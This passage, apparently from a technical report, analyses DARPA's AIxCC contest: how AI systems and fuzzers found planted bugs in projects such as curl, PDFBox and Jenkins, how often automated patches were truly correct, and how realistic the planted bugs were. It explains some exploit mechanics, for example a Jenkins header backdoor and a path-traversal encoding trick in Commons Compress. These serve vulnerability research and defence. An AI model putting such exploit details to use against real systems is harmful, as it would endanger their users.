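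Part of the explanation is that the organisers made some bugs easy to find on purpose. According to their documents, they wanted the challenges in projects such as shadowsocks-libev and systemd to test patching and the handling of duplicates, so fuzzers could find most of the bugs there.

### Why Java was harder

Many of the C bugs are memory errors, which a fuzzer can trigger by accident, much as almost any long name overflows the buffer in the address-card program. Many of the 23 Java bugs instead let an attacker make the program open a forbidden file, run a system command or contact an address of the attacker's choice. To prove a bug like this, an input must reach the dangerous function and also make the program pass it a harmful value.

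In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this defeats Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer. They collected 54 Java vulnerabilities from 22 projects, a different set from the one in the final, and ran 50 copies of Jazzer for 24 hours on each of 53 harnesses. Jazzer triggered eight of the bugs. It reached the dangerous function without triggering the bug in 21 other cases, and didn't reach the function in the remaining 25. The experiment took 63,600 CPU-hours, about seven times as much computing as the one on the contest bugs, yet the share of Java bugs found was about the same (15%, compared with 17% for the contest bugs). More computing alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

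In the semifinal, for example, the organisers planted a backdoor in Jenkins, a server that automates software builds. The backdoor runs a system command if a web request contains a header called "x-evil-backdoor" with the right value. To check the value, the program calculates its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hash of the phrase "breakin the law". Changing a single letter changes the whole hash, so a fuzzer gets no sign that its guesses are closer to the phrase. A language model can read the phrase in the source code and copy it.

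Fleischer and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, also tested a system that combines Jazzer with two agents, one for reaching dangerous functions and one for turning the resulting inputs into proofs. It triggered 41 of the 54 bugs, including seven that neither the agents nor Jazzer could find alone. The experiment cost about $3,050, compared with $3,260 for the large Jazzer experiment.

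### What the competing systems added

Of the 22 contest bugs that only the competing systems found, 15 were in delta scans, where a model could start from the code change. Starting there helped even when the route to the faulty code was hard to follow. In two curl challenges, the program chose which function to call at run time, using an address stored in memory, so the source code didn't state directly which function would run next, but the systems still found inputs that reached the bugs.

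Other bugs required an input with a complicated structure. PDFBox, for example, had a flaw in how it read XFA forms, which store their contents as XML inside a PDF. To trigger it, a system had to build a valid PDF containing a form whose XML referred to something outside the file. A fuzzer that changes random bytes will usually break the PDF or the XML before it produces such a reference. A model that has learned both formats can write a script that builds the file.

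Some inputs also had to satisfy a condition that gives a fuzzer no useful feedback, such as matching a regular expression (a pattern that describes which strings are allowed) or decompressing without errors. One challenge had a bug of this kind in Commons Compress, a Java library for archives. An archive can contain a file named `../../secret`, where each `../` means "go up one folder", so a careless program may write the file outside the intended folder. The library cleaned up the path before decoding it, so an attacker could write each `../` as `%2e%2e%2f`, which looked harmless during the cleanup and became `../` when decoded. A fuzzer would have to produce this encoding by chance, but a model can detect that the two steps are in the wrong order.

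Zhang and colleagues credit most of the 22 bugs to language models. Few teams added advanced fuzzing techniques, yet most found bugs that the plain fuzzers missed. FuzzingBrain is their clearest evidence, because it added only language models to standard parallel fuzzing and still found several of these bugs.

That is good evidence that the models helped, but not that they account for all 22. The competing systems had up to 12 hours for a full scan, twice as long as the fuzzers had in the laboratory, and five teams had collected sample files in advance. Rerunning the systems with their models switched off would separate the models' contribution from these advantages. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a platform that could make such tests easier. The platform runs the contest systems side by side with fixed limits on processors, memory and model spending, and lets them exchange inputs, proofs and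 patches.

### Bugs lost to ordinary engineering problems

The competing systems also missed bugs that the plain fuzzers found. When one system missed such a bug, another team's system usually caught it, and only two of these bugs were missed by all seven systems. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to practical obstacles.

One bug in the video decoder dav1d was an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect this, because the program isn't misusing memory at that point, but another standard sanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, does. Buttercup was the only system that handled this bug successfully.

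A bug in systemd crashed the program only the second time it processed the same input. The organisers replayed each proof 100 times by default, so they would have accepted that input as proof of the bug. But some systems replayed it only once before deciding whether to submit it, got no crash, and discarded it.

Unusual builds caused trouble too. One challenge based on the image library libavif used a testing framework that starts its fuzzer in a way the systems weren't designed for. The PDFBox challenges downloaded their own copy of Jazzer, bypassing the teams' installed versions. Some systems also found several overflows in shadowsocks-libev but merged them as duplicates, as described earlier.

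All of these problems have simple fixes once somebody knows about them, such as building with a second sanitizer or replaying each input several times. But they occurred even though the organisers had put every project into a standard format and the teams had been through three rehearsals. A system that runs on thousands of less uniform projects will keep running into unexpected cases, and each one can make it miss a bug that an ordinary fuzzer would find.

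### How one hang hid other bugs

One PDFBox harness, which extracts the text from a PDF, could reach six known vulnerabilities. Four made the program run for too long, and two made it use too much memory. By the totals above, five Java bugs were found by neither the competing systems nor the fuzzers. If all five were behind this harness, only one of its six vulnerabilities was triggered.

If the harness normally processes 500 files a second and the fuzzer stops each test after 25 seconds, a file that causes an endless loop takes as long as 12,500 ordinary tests. Many variations of that file will hang as well, so the fuzzer soon spends most of its time waiting. In PDFBox, once a fuzzer had triggered one of the timeouts, repeated hangs kept it from exploring the code that contained both memory bugs.

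Even a system that triggered a second timeout might not have recognised it as new. An overflow stops the program at a particular line, but a timeout stops it wherever it is when time runs out. The same loop can therefore produce different stack traces, and different loops can produce similar ones.

A human developer would fix the first bug and then continue fuzzing the repaired program. All seven systems could write patches, so in principle they could have done the same in a private copy of the project. None tried it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the complexity and the risk. A bad patch could stop the fuzzer from reaching other bugs or create crashes that don't occur in the original code. But finding one bug at a time is normal in real projects, so a system that searches without supervision needs a way to get past the bugs it has already found.

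### Would standard tools have won a prize?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard techniques, run reliably for the whole round, would have placed in the top three. This claim depends on an off-the-shelf agent to write patches, because fuzzers alone would have earned at most 68 points for proving 34 bugs, and Theori finished third with 210.7. A system that proved, patched and bundled each bug immediately would have earned 12 points per bug and needed 18 bugs to pass Theori. If it had finished each one halfway through a challenge, it would have earned 9 points per bug and needed 24.

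That seems achievable, but the laboratory fuzzers ran only on harnesses that led to a known vulnerability, while a competitor would have had to try them all. The 48 challenges had about 780 harnesses, counting a project's harnesses again for each challenge that used it. Running each harness once on sixteen cores for six hours would take roughly 75,000 CPU-hours. At about five cents per CPU-hour, the price implied by Fleischer and colleagues' costs, that would be under $4,000, a small part of the $85,000 cloud budget.

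Finding enough machines would have been harder than paying for them. The six Wireshark delta scans alone had 282 harnesses, and running 16 cores on each harness at the same time would have taken over 4,500 cores. The builds would also have filled the disks, which is probably what brought down Buttercup and RoboDuck. A simple system might have won a prize, but only if it had been more reliable than most of the finalists.

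The study comes from people with a stake in the contest, including members of competing teams from Georgia Tech, Texas A&M and the company SIFT, which built Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the contest. They had little reason to exaggerate how well a plain fuzzer does against their own systems. Their explanation of the missed bugs deserves more caution, because blaming a system's engineering is kinder to the teams than blaming its ability to find bugs.

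### Later runs with newer models

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor to FuzzingBrain on the 40 C vulnerabilities, using Claude 4.5 models from late 2025. The new system found 36 of them, whereas in the final Atlantis had found 29 and the original FuzzingBrain 14. The 36 included both of the curl bugs that neither the finalists nor the plain fuzzers could trigger. The run cost about $1,790, or roughly $50 for each bug found.

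Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, found 26 bugs using the model Claude Opus 4.5 and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge. That was four fewer than the plain fuzzers had found in the earlier experiment.

FuzzingBrain V2 comes with the kind of test that is missing for the seven finalists, since its developers switched off one part at a time:

| Version | Bugs found, of 40 | Hard bugs found, of 12 |
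|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 | 9 |
| Without the general background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| Without the tools that show which code an input ran | 28 | 1 |
| Without the model-guided search for proofs | 19 | 0 |

The background fuzzer mainly saved time. Without it, the system found only one fewer bug but took about twice as long on average to find a bug in a delta scan. The models did most of the difficult work, but without information about what happened when their inputs ran, they could seldom determine why an input had failed to reach the suspicious code.

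The distinction between bugs that need a model and bugs that don't is less clear than it appears from these numbers. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzers missed one bug in curl and another in Mongoose, a networking library, yet the background fuzzer in FuzzingBrain V2 found each within about two minutes. A fuzzer's success depends heavily on its starting inputs and settings, and in FuzzingBrain V2 a model can supply some of those inputs.

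The four bugs that FuzzingBrain V2 missed include the systemd bug that crashes only on the second run, the libavif bug with the unusual build, and one of the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev. Plain fuzzers had found all three. Sheng and colleagues think another bug blocked the shadowsocks-libev overflow, much as happened in PDFBox. Better models had solved the encryption problems in curl, but the system still had some of the practical problems that had made the finalists miss bugs. Together, the plain fuzzers, the finalists and FuzzingBrain V2 have now found all 40 C bugs.

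The 36 is not directly comparable with the scores in the final. The researchers gave FuzzingBrain V2 the right harness and sanitizer for each bug, and they knew the contest's bugs when they built it. AIxCC has published the challenges, so newer models may have been trained on material about them. The test also left out the 23 Java bugs, on which the finalists had gained most over a plain fuzzer.

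Even a strong model can miss a bug because it decides too early that the code is safe. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the contest's version of Little CMS, a library that converts colours from one format to another. An image format specifies how many values it stores for each pixel, such as three for red, green and blue. That number must match the type of colour the library expects. One function compares the format's colour type with the expected one, but it skips the comparison when the format uses a special setting that means "any type". A model that reads this function may still conclude that the numbers always match. An attacker can use the setting to declare 13 values per pixel where the library expects one, and the program later tries to read 13 values from a four-byte buffer.

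An agent that considers this code safe has no reason to test it. Code-Augur therefore has the model write its assumption that the two numbers are equal into the program as an *assertion*, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. A fuzzer then looks for an input that breaks the assertion, which is easier than finding one that also survives the later steps and causes the crash. If the fuzzer succeeds, the model examines the result to decide whether it has found a vulnerability or misunderstood the code.

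Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur with two models on contest tasks and on a second set of known bugs. It found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis. Code-Augur uses the fuzzer in a new way, to check both suspected bugs and the model's reasons for calling code safe.

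## Whether the patches were correct

A patch may count as successful if it stops the known crash, if it also passes the project's tests, or only if it is semantically correct, meaning that it removes the cause of the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. The same patches can have very different success rates under these three standards.

In the original address-card program, for example, the patch that rejects names over 150 bytes stops a 200-byte proof of vulnerability but not a 100-byte one. The patch that rejects names over 32 bytes can pass the tests and still refuse valid cards.

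In the final, a patch had to stop every team's proofs and pass the project's tests. Kim and colleagues write that the organisers also reviewed the patches by hand after the round. The 43 bugs that DARPA counts as patched therefore met a higher standard than the automatic tests alone. But Zhang and colleagues list evaluating semantic correctness among the areas the contest left to future editions, so maintainers might not have accepted all 43 fixes.

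### Two general agents on the same bugs

The results of the final can't show how hard the bugs were to fix, because a system might have failed to patch a bug only because it never found the bug or had already stopped working. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave all 63 known vulnerabilities to two agents in the laboratory, MultiRetrieval (one of the patch agents in Atlantis) and an August 2025 version of Claude Code. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024, before the challenges for the final existed.

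For each bug, the agents received the sanitizer's report, the stack trace and a true proof. They had three runs per bug and could submit up to three patches per run. The researchers built each patched program, replayed the proof and ran the project's tests. Two experts then read the patches that passed.

| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed every automatic check | 57 | 53 |
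| Rejected by the reviewers | 26 (46%) | 20 (38%) |
| Bugs correctly fixed, of 63 | 31 | 33 |

MultiRetrieval fixed about half the bugs in the contest, but without the reviewers it would have seemed to fix nearly all of them. Reviewing the patches was also more expensive than running the models, which cost $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code. The review took one person a full week for each agent.

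Together the two agents fixed 36 bugs. In most cases, the cause was close to the crash and the repair was well known, such as adding a length check or a null check, or changing an unsafe setting in an XML parser. Some of the bugs were planted backdoors with a telltale "flag" string beside them, and the agents only had to delete the backdoor code.

The competing systems patched 43 bugs in the final, including 16 that neither agent could fix. They failed on nine that at least one of the agents had fixed, usually because they had no proof, too little time or a broken component. Neither the systems nor the agents fixed another 11 bugs, seven of them in Java. Four of the seven were infinite loops, which leave patch agents without a useful stack trace. Another was a regular expression that takes extremely long to process certain texts. To repair it, an agent has to work out which text is the worst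 case, which the models could not do reliably.

### How a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong

The clearest examples of patches that treated only the symptom were those for infinite loops in PDFBox and the office-document library POI. The agents often set a fixed limit on how many times the loop could run. A limit of 10,000 iterations, for example, ends the hang but leaves the loop's exit condition wrong, and a long but harmless document may now hit the limit.

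In three projects, the agents fixed only part of the problem. The networking library Mongoose keeps its code both in separate source files and in one large combined file. The crash reports listed the separate files, so the agents patched those and left the same flaw in the combined one. In the other two projects, code used memory that the program had already released. The agents corrected the code that had crashed but not the memory function that caused the mistake, so other code that calls the function remained at risk. In the final, however, three systems corrected repeated mistakes in shadowsocks-libev that they had no proofs for.

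Other patches removed the flaw but changed what the program does. The image library libavif converts pictures from a format that stores brightness and colour separately into ordinary red, green and blue values. The result for each pixel depends on its neighbours. One patch mishandled those neighbours, so the colours along the edges came out wrong, although the project's tests still passed. Archives can contain links between files, and the library Commons Compress should check that a link doesn't lead outside the destination folder. One patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones, which would break if somebody moved the unpacked folder.

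A few patches introduced new bugs. One for shadowsocks-libev added an extra `break` statement, so the program could never reach part of its encoding code. Another, for systemd, deleted a call that frees memory, so the program leaked a little memory each time it ran that code.

The Wireshark patches failed because the systems lacked specialised knowledge. A network packet includes a field for its length, which an attacker can make as large as they like. Wireshark has separate functions for this stated length and the packet's actual length, and several patches used the stated length to protect a buffer. These checks look correct to anyone who doesn't know which function to trust. Correctly patching another Wireshark bug, which involved a protocol for industrial cameras, required knowing how the project manages the standard memory addresses that such cameras use to identify themselves.

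### How accurate the competing systems were

The competing systems' accuracy in the final ranged from 23% to 100%. The table lists Zhang and colleagues' figures and the checks each system ran before submitting a patch.

| System | Patches counted | Accuracy | Proofs replayed before submission | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per vulnerability | Five minutes of fuzzing, a model's judgement |
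| Atlantis | 37 | 84% | All | A model's judgement |
| Buttercup | 24 | 79% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | – |
| BugBuster | 4 | 75% | All | – |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33% | One | – |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 32% | All | – |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 23% | Up to five | Brief fuzzing and a model's judgement, only for patches without a proof |

The low figures for RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain reflect not only misunderstood flaws but also broken builds, patches for flaws the systems had only suspected, and the bursts of possible duplicates mentioned earlier. RoboDuck's one-in-three figure therefore doesn't measure how often it succeeded when it made a serious attempt to fix a proven bug.

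Zhang and colleagues treat the remaining 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's as semantically incorrect. These error rates are about half those of the two laboratory agents, even though one of those agents, MultiRetrieval, was part of Atlantis. Better checking probably explains some of the difference. The laboratory agents also had to attempt all 63 bugs, while the systems in the competition mostly patched bugs they had triggered, which may have been easier to repair.

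Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tended to replay several proofs, fuzz the patched program or have a model reflect on its own work. These checks all make sense, but seven systems are too few to show how much any of the checks helped. RoboDuck replayed every proof it had and still ranked near the bottom for accuracy.

Artiphishell's record of 11 correct patches out of 11 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that gets each patch right 84% of the time, as Atlantis did, would still have about a one-in-seven chance of matching it. Zhang and colleagues also note that Artiphishell's strict filtering and the particular bugs it patched may explain the result.

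### Newer agents on the same bugs

In a follow-up, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta tested the models available in February 2026 on the same 63 bugs. The team combined five models with four coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, in ten pairings. Each agent had up to three attempts at a bug and received the error messages after a failure. Team members then manually reviewed all 630 resulting patches, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

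| | Bugs correctly fixed, of 63 | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | 33 (52%) | 62% |
| Weakest agents, early 2026 | About 36 (57%) | About 60% |
| Best agents, early 2026 | About 45 (71%) | About 80% |

The comparison may understate the progress, since Claude Code had three runs at each bug in 2025 and the newer agents had one. Most of the gain came from better judgement about what to change. The 45 correct patches were 80% of those that passed the automatic checks, so about 56 passed, only slightly more than Claude Code's 53 in the earlier experiment.

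The choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding tool. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 clearly improved the results, while switching tools typically changed the total by only a few patches. With one run for each combination of model and tool, differences that small could be chance.

The reviewers found 145 patches that passed every automatic check and were still wrong. They involved 34 of the 63 bugs, so for the other 29, no agent produced a patch that fooled the tests. Team Atlanta sorted the wrong patches by type, and some had more than one problem:

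| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke the program's intended behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom instead of the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relied on the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Used an unsuitable security strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether the patch was correct | 4 |

Several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but made the function return early, which skipped work it should still have done. Others enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the calculation that had made it one element too small. In a challenge based on the Java logging library Log4j2, text in a log message could make the program look up an object on another computer. Many agents restricted these lookups to a list of approved protocols, when the right repair was to disable them.

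Replaying more proofs or fuzzing the patched program for longer can expose a weak check, because some input will still cause a crash. Neither method will catch most of the patches in the largest group, because they remove the crash and do damage that appears only when somebody uses the program normally.

Team Atlanta also tried to select correct patches automatically. It collected several agents' patches for the same bug, all of which had passed the tests, and asked a model to choose the best one. In almost every trial, the chosen patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent. Adding candidates from more than three agents rarely helped. The team thinks a patch that only hides a crash or is needlessly complicated is easier to recognise next to a clean one, but choosing among candidates can't help when all of them are wrong.

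### Automatic tests for unwanted changes

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built automatic tests for incomplete repairs and for changes in behaviour. They used a fuzzer to produce many crashing inputs for each bug, because a patch might stop only the original one. They also prepared a reference patch by hand, then ran harmless inputs through the program with the agent's patch and with the reference patch. The agent's patch passed if both versions gave the same results, no sanitizer raised an error and all the working unit tests still passed.

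The benchmark has 213 C and C++ bugs from 32 real projects. Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on it, including the patching agents of Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck. The three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of cases. When they also had to stop the other crashing inputs, their success rate fell to between 75% and 82%, and with the behaviour tests added it fell to about half. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and spending more on the models didn't change that.

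One of the team's examples comes from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and an interpreter runs them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list for the interpreter to read. A wrong number in the compiler caused it to skip this step for one kind of call with exactly 15 arguments. The interpreter then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and crashed.

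mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent, however, added a check at the point of the crash to see whether the value really was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere could still cause one. And if the first argument happened to be a list, the program took its contents for the full set of arguments and calculated a wrong answer without any warning.

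Shen and colleagues chose only bugs like this, whose repair lies outside the functions in the stack trace, so their result of about one half is weak evidence about simple overflows. Their test does show a tendency to patch functions in the stack trace even when the repair belongs elsewhere, which would be easy to miss in an easier test. On SEC-bench, an older set of public bugs, Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the stack trace in 81% of its patches. For the 92 bugs whose real repair was somewhere else, the figure was still 64%.

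On average, about a quarter of the agents' patches in SEC-bench closely resembled the ones developers had written years earlier, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. Some of the similarity may have another cause, since programmers who fix the same missing check often write nearly the same line. AIxCC largely avoids the problem of models having already seen the fixes, because its bugs were planted.

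Strict tests can also reject good patches. *cve bench* tested five models on 20 real vulnerabilities. Correcting its tests raised every model's score by three to seven percentage points, and after the correction the best model's score was half. PatchBench's comparison with a reference patch carries a similar risk, because there may be more than one reasonable way to handle an unusual input.

Human programmers don't always meet the strictest standard either. Shen and colleagues examined the developers' original fixes for their benchmark, found that some had not removed the cause of the flaw, and discarded those cases.

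### Six complex vulnerabilities

The lowest success rates come from *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026), by the security company 1Password. The company tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The vulnerabilities had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The company chose only vulnerabilities whose official fix involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

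*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet behind the announcement, describes three ways of working. The model wrote a patch in one attempt, improved it using an automatic check, or explored freely. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which differed in style and in how complete and correct their information was. The two models made 20 attempts at each combination, producing 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

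| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. 1Password also reports that over a third of the patches in the first two rows were fragile, because they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a Java library, a user's text could reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters, when the proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one.

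These rates are much lower than those in the contest, probably mainly because of the choice of bugs. About half of the contest's vulnerabilities had a repair that a simple agent could find near the crash, whereas 1Password deliberately left such cases out. It also set a demanding standard, requiring a patch to close every known way of exploiting the flaw. Some prompts gave the models a wrong cause or a wrong repair, and only 15% of the resulting patches were clean fixes. Carefully checked, correct guidance raised the share only to 31%, so misleading prompts explain a small part of the gap.

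The study has drawn heavy criticism. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review that Trail of Bits published in September 2026. The reviewers found that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the researchers used only the default settings for how long a model reasons. The reviewers also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task. That figure is consistent with 1Password's 26%, because blocking one known exploit is the lowest of the three standards.

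The grading is a more serious weakness. Experts read the patches in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but Mierczuk and colleagues had the two models grade their own and each other's work, and sent disagreements to a human. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), objects that by the paper's own account this system missed most of the defects it should have caught. Missed defects alone would put the true share of clean fixes below 26%, but a grader that unreliable may also have rejected good patches, so the exact percentages don't deserve much trust. The thousands of patches also cover only six vulnerabilities. 1Password says success varied widely among them, so another six might have given a very different average.

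Both sides have something to gain. 1Password sells security software, and the study was the first from its new research team. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a programme that uses AI to find and fix bugs in open-source projects (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, Trail of Bits, 2026), and the 1Password paper criticises two of that programme's patches. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) also criticises the 1Password paper harshly. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits and notes that all three of the 1Password paper's authors did too.

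1Password has since acknowledged that its restrictions may have limited the models' performance, and has suggested testing whether stronger automatic checks would change the results. Anthropic, which 1Password asked for comment, recommended checking patches by running them as well as reading them, and leaving the final decision to experts.

Reviewing patches still takes experts' time. Mierczuk and colleagues, quoted by Wheeler, argue that someone who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. The argument is much weaker for a simple flaw such as a missing length check, where a maintainer who knows the code can usually judge the patch in a few minutes.

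## How closely the planted bugs resemble real ones

The organisers planted bugs partly because they needed to know the total number of bugs to calculate a success rate. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) points out that nobody can measure how many bugs a tool misses, or how often it raises a false alarm, without programs whose bugs are already known.

Zhang and colleagues note that new bugs also kept language models from relying on memory. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on a tool that uses language models to search for vulnerabilities, cites studies in which models did much better on test items that had leaked into their training data than on new ones.

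These are good reasons to plant bugs, but even when the bugs are new and their number is known, they can be much easier to find than those in real software.

### How the organisers made the bugs

The organisers modelled most of the 63 known vulnerabilities on past ones. DARPA described the planted bugs as "designed to mimic real-world issues", and its rules let the organisers add new features as well as flaws to a project.

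The bugs were spread unevenly, with 12 in Wireshark, nine in PDFBox and seven in POI. Some were also closely related, such as the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

The organisers deliberately made bugs easy to find in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd. These three projects contained 21 of the 63 bugs, and more than half of the 40 in C.

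Thirty of the bugs came with a code change that showed the systems where to look. The shortest change was about 0.2% of the code in Commons Compress, and the longest was about 3% of the code in libavif.

### Six bugs in curl

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, and a very large number of devices use it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *AIxCC curl details*, looked up what the organisers had done to his project. All five curl challenges were delta scans, and they contained six planted bugs:

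| Challenge | Added code | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Support for an invented protocol, "totallyfineprotocl" | Uses a null pointer |
| 10 | A parser for the X-Powered-By header in web responses | Copies the header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length |
| 10 | Support for a second invented protocol | Uses a null pointer |
| 20 | A new login method for DICT, a protocol for looking up words | Treats outside text as a format string |
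| 20 | A list of the seconds in a minute, written as text | Has no entry for a leap second |
| 24 | Support for a third invented protocol | Uses a null pointer |
| 44 | – | None planted |

A null pointer holds the address zero, where a program normally has no usable memory, so the program crashes when it tries to read or write there. The header bug is almost the same as the one in the address-card program.

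The format-string bug involves a curl function that replaces codes such as `%s` in a template with values and sends the resulting text. The programmer is supposed to supply both the template and the values. If the program uses outside text as the template, an attacker can include a `%s` with no matching value, and the function will read whatever is in memory instead.

The last bug in challenge 20 involves a list with entries for seconds 0 to 59. Clocks occasionally add a leap second, numbered 60, which makes the program read past the end of the list.

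Stenberg called the bugs "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them. He thought future contests would need harder ones, which he acknowledged would mean more work for the organisers. He also said he had hardly looked at the other projects. Challenge 44 puzzled him because it listed no vulnerabilities. It was one of eight delta scans in which the organisers had planted none, so systems could score only by finding real flaws.

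Yet two of these six bugs were not found by any of the seven systems. Zhang and colleagues trace the difficulty to the steps an input had to pass through before it reached each flaw. For one bug, these were a series of bit operations, and for the other, they were AES, a standard encryption method, and Base64, which writes binary data as ordinary characters.

Suppose the address-card program decoded and decrypted every card before reading it. The missing length check would be just as easy to see, but to trigger the overflow, a system would have to write a card with a long name, encrypt it with the right key and settings, and convert the result to Base64. A small mistake in the encryption would garble the card, and the program would reject it without indicating what had gone wrong. The models of 2025 tended to make an error in one of these steps, though FuzzingBrain V2 later triggered both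 curl bugs.

Stenberg was judging how easy the mistakes were to see, and he had only the part of the code shown on the contest's website. His verdict therefore doesn't contradict the systems' failure.

### Simple mistakes and odd surroundings

A planted bug can be simple and still realistic. *FixReverter* (Zenong Zhang, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) studied the fixes for 814 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in well-known C projects. In 155 cases, developers had added a check that stops the code from continuing when a value is invalid. Real programmers often forget such checks, so a missing check is a reasonable bug to plant.

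The code around the mistake is less natural. "totallyfineprotocl" is an invented protocol with no real use, and some other planted bugs were backdoors with a telltale "flag" string beside them. A model may detect that such code doesn't belong in the project and examine it more closely than an ordinary function. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a study that had a language model insert vulnerabilities into public code, also warns that a sudden change of style can give a bug away. One could measure the effect in AIxCC by giving the invented protocols ordinary names, removing the flag strings and running the same systems again.

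*BugPilot* (2025) had coding agents add features to real projects and kept the bugs they introduced by accident. These bugs had a more natural mix of types than deliberately planted ones. The AIxCC organisers also hid bugs in new features, but in curl they seem to have invented the feature to hold the bug.

A bug that looks natural may still be easy to find. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience tried to tell artificial bugs from real ones. They were right in 55% of 377 attempts, hardly better than guessing, and they mistook more than half of the artificial bugs for real ones. But they were shown each bug next to its fix, whereas a system searching a large project has to find the bug first.

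### Putting old bugs back

After publishing his account, Stenberg heard that the general idea had been to reinsert vulnerabilities from the projects' past. He didn't know why the organisers hadn't done this for curl. One likely reason is that a model could have learned about the old bugs and their fixes in training. Old bugs can also be hard to reinsert.

The best-known attempt to plant real bugs is *Magma* (2020), a collection for testing fuzzers. Its developers put 118 bugs from the history of seven projects back into recent versions of the code by undoing the fixes. The collection later grew to 138 bugs, but *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 of these stopped working as the projects changed. The team tried to repair them but gave up on 11.

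Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, tried to put 32 of Magma's bugs into the latest versions of their projects. Undoing the fix by hand was enough for 17. For nine more, they also had to undo later changes, and they could not restore the other six. In about half of the cases where a later change interfered, that change had altered how the program checked or processed its input. Newer checks can therefore stop any harmful input from reaching an old flaw that has been put back in the code.

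The organisers could choose between real bugs that a model might remember and new bugs that might be too easy. They could also have reinserted old flaws in a disguised form. The phrase "modelled on past vulnerabilities" may describe something close to that for other projects, but the invented protocols in curl don't look like an example of it.

Magma also gives some idea of how much harder real bugs are for a fuzzer. Hazimeh and colleagues ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on the updated collection of 127 bugs. The fuzzers reached the faulty code of 77 bugs and triggered 43, or 34% of the collection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, plain fuzzers found 75% of the planted C bugs. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although the projects were different and the AIxCC fuzzers had three attempts and 16 processor cores for each harness.

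Even Magma may be too easy a test for a system meant to find unknown flaws, because it contains only bugs that people had already found.

### Do results on artificial bugs carry over?

Researchers have studied the realism of planted bugs most closely for LAVA, an automatic method that Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016. LAVA finds input bytes that a program reads but hardly uses. Suppose a program reads address cards, and each card includes a four-byte photo number that the program ignores. LAVA could add a line that crashes the program whenever this number equals 1,816,821,281. The method can produce many bugs, each with an input that triggers it.

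A fuzzer that guesses the photo number at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. But the program contains the number, so a fuzzer can find it quickly if it has a list of the program's constants to try. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. In a set of one-day runs, AFL found 15 of 861 artificial bugs without such a list and 655 with one. Such a list would help far less with a real bug that doesn't depend on one special number.

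That test was part of a much larger experiment, in which Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 modified programs for a total of 733,000 CPU-hours. The fuzzers found most of the artificial bugs but none of the 50 or more publicly known real bugs in the same programs.

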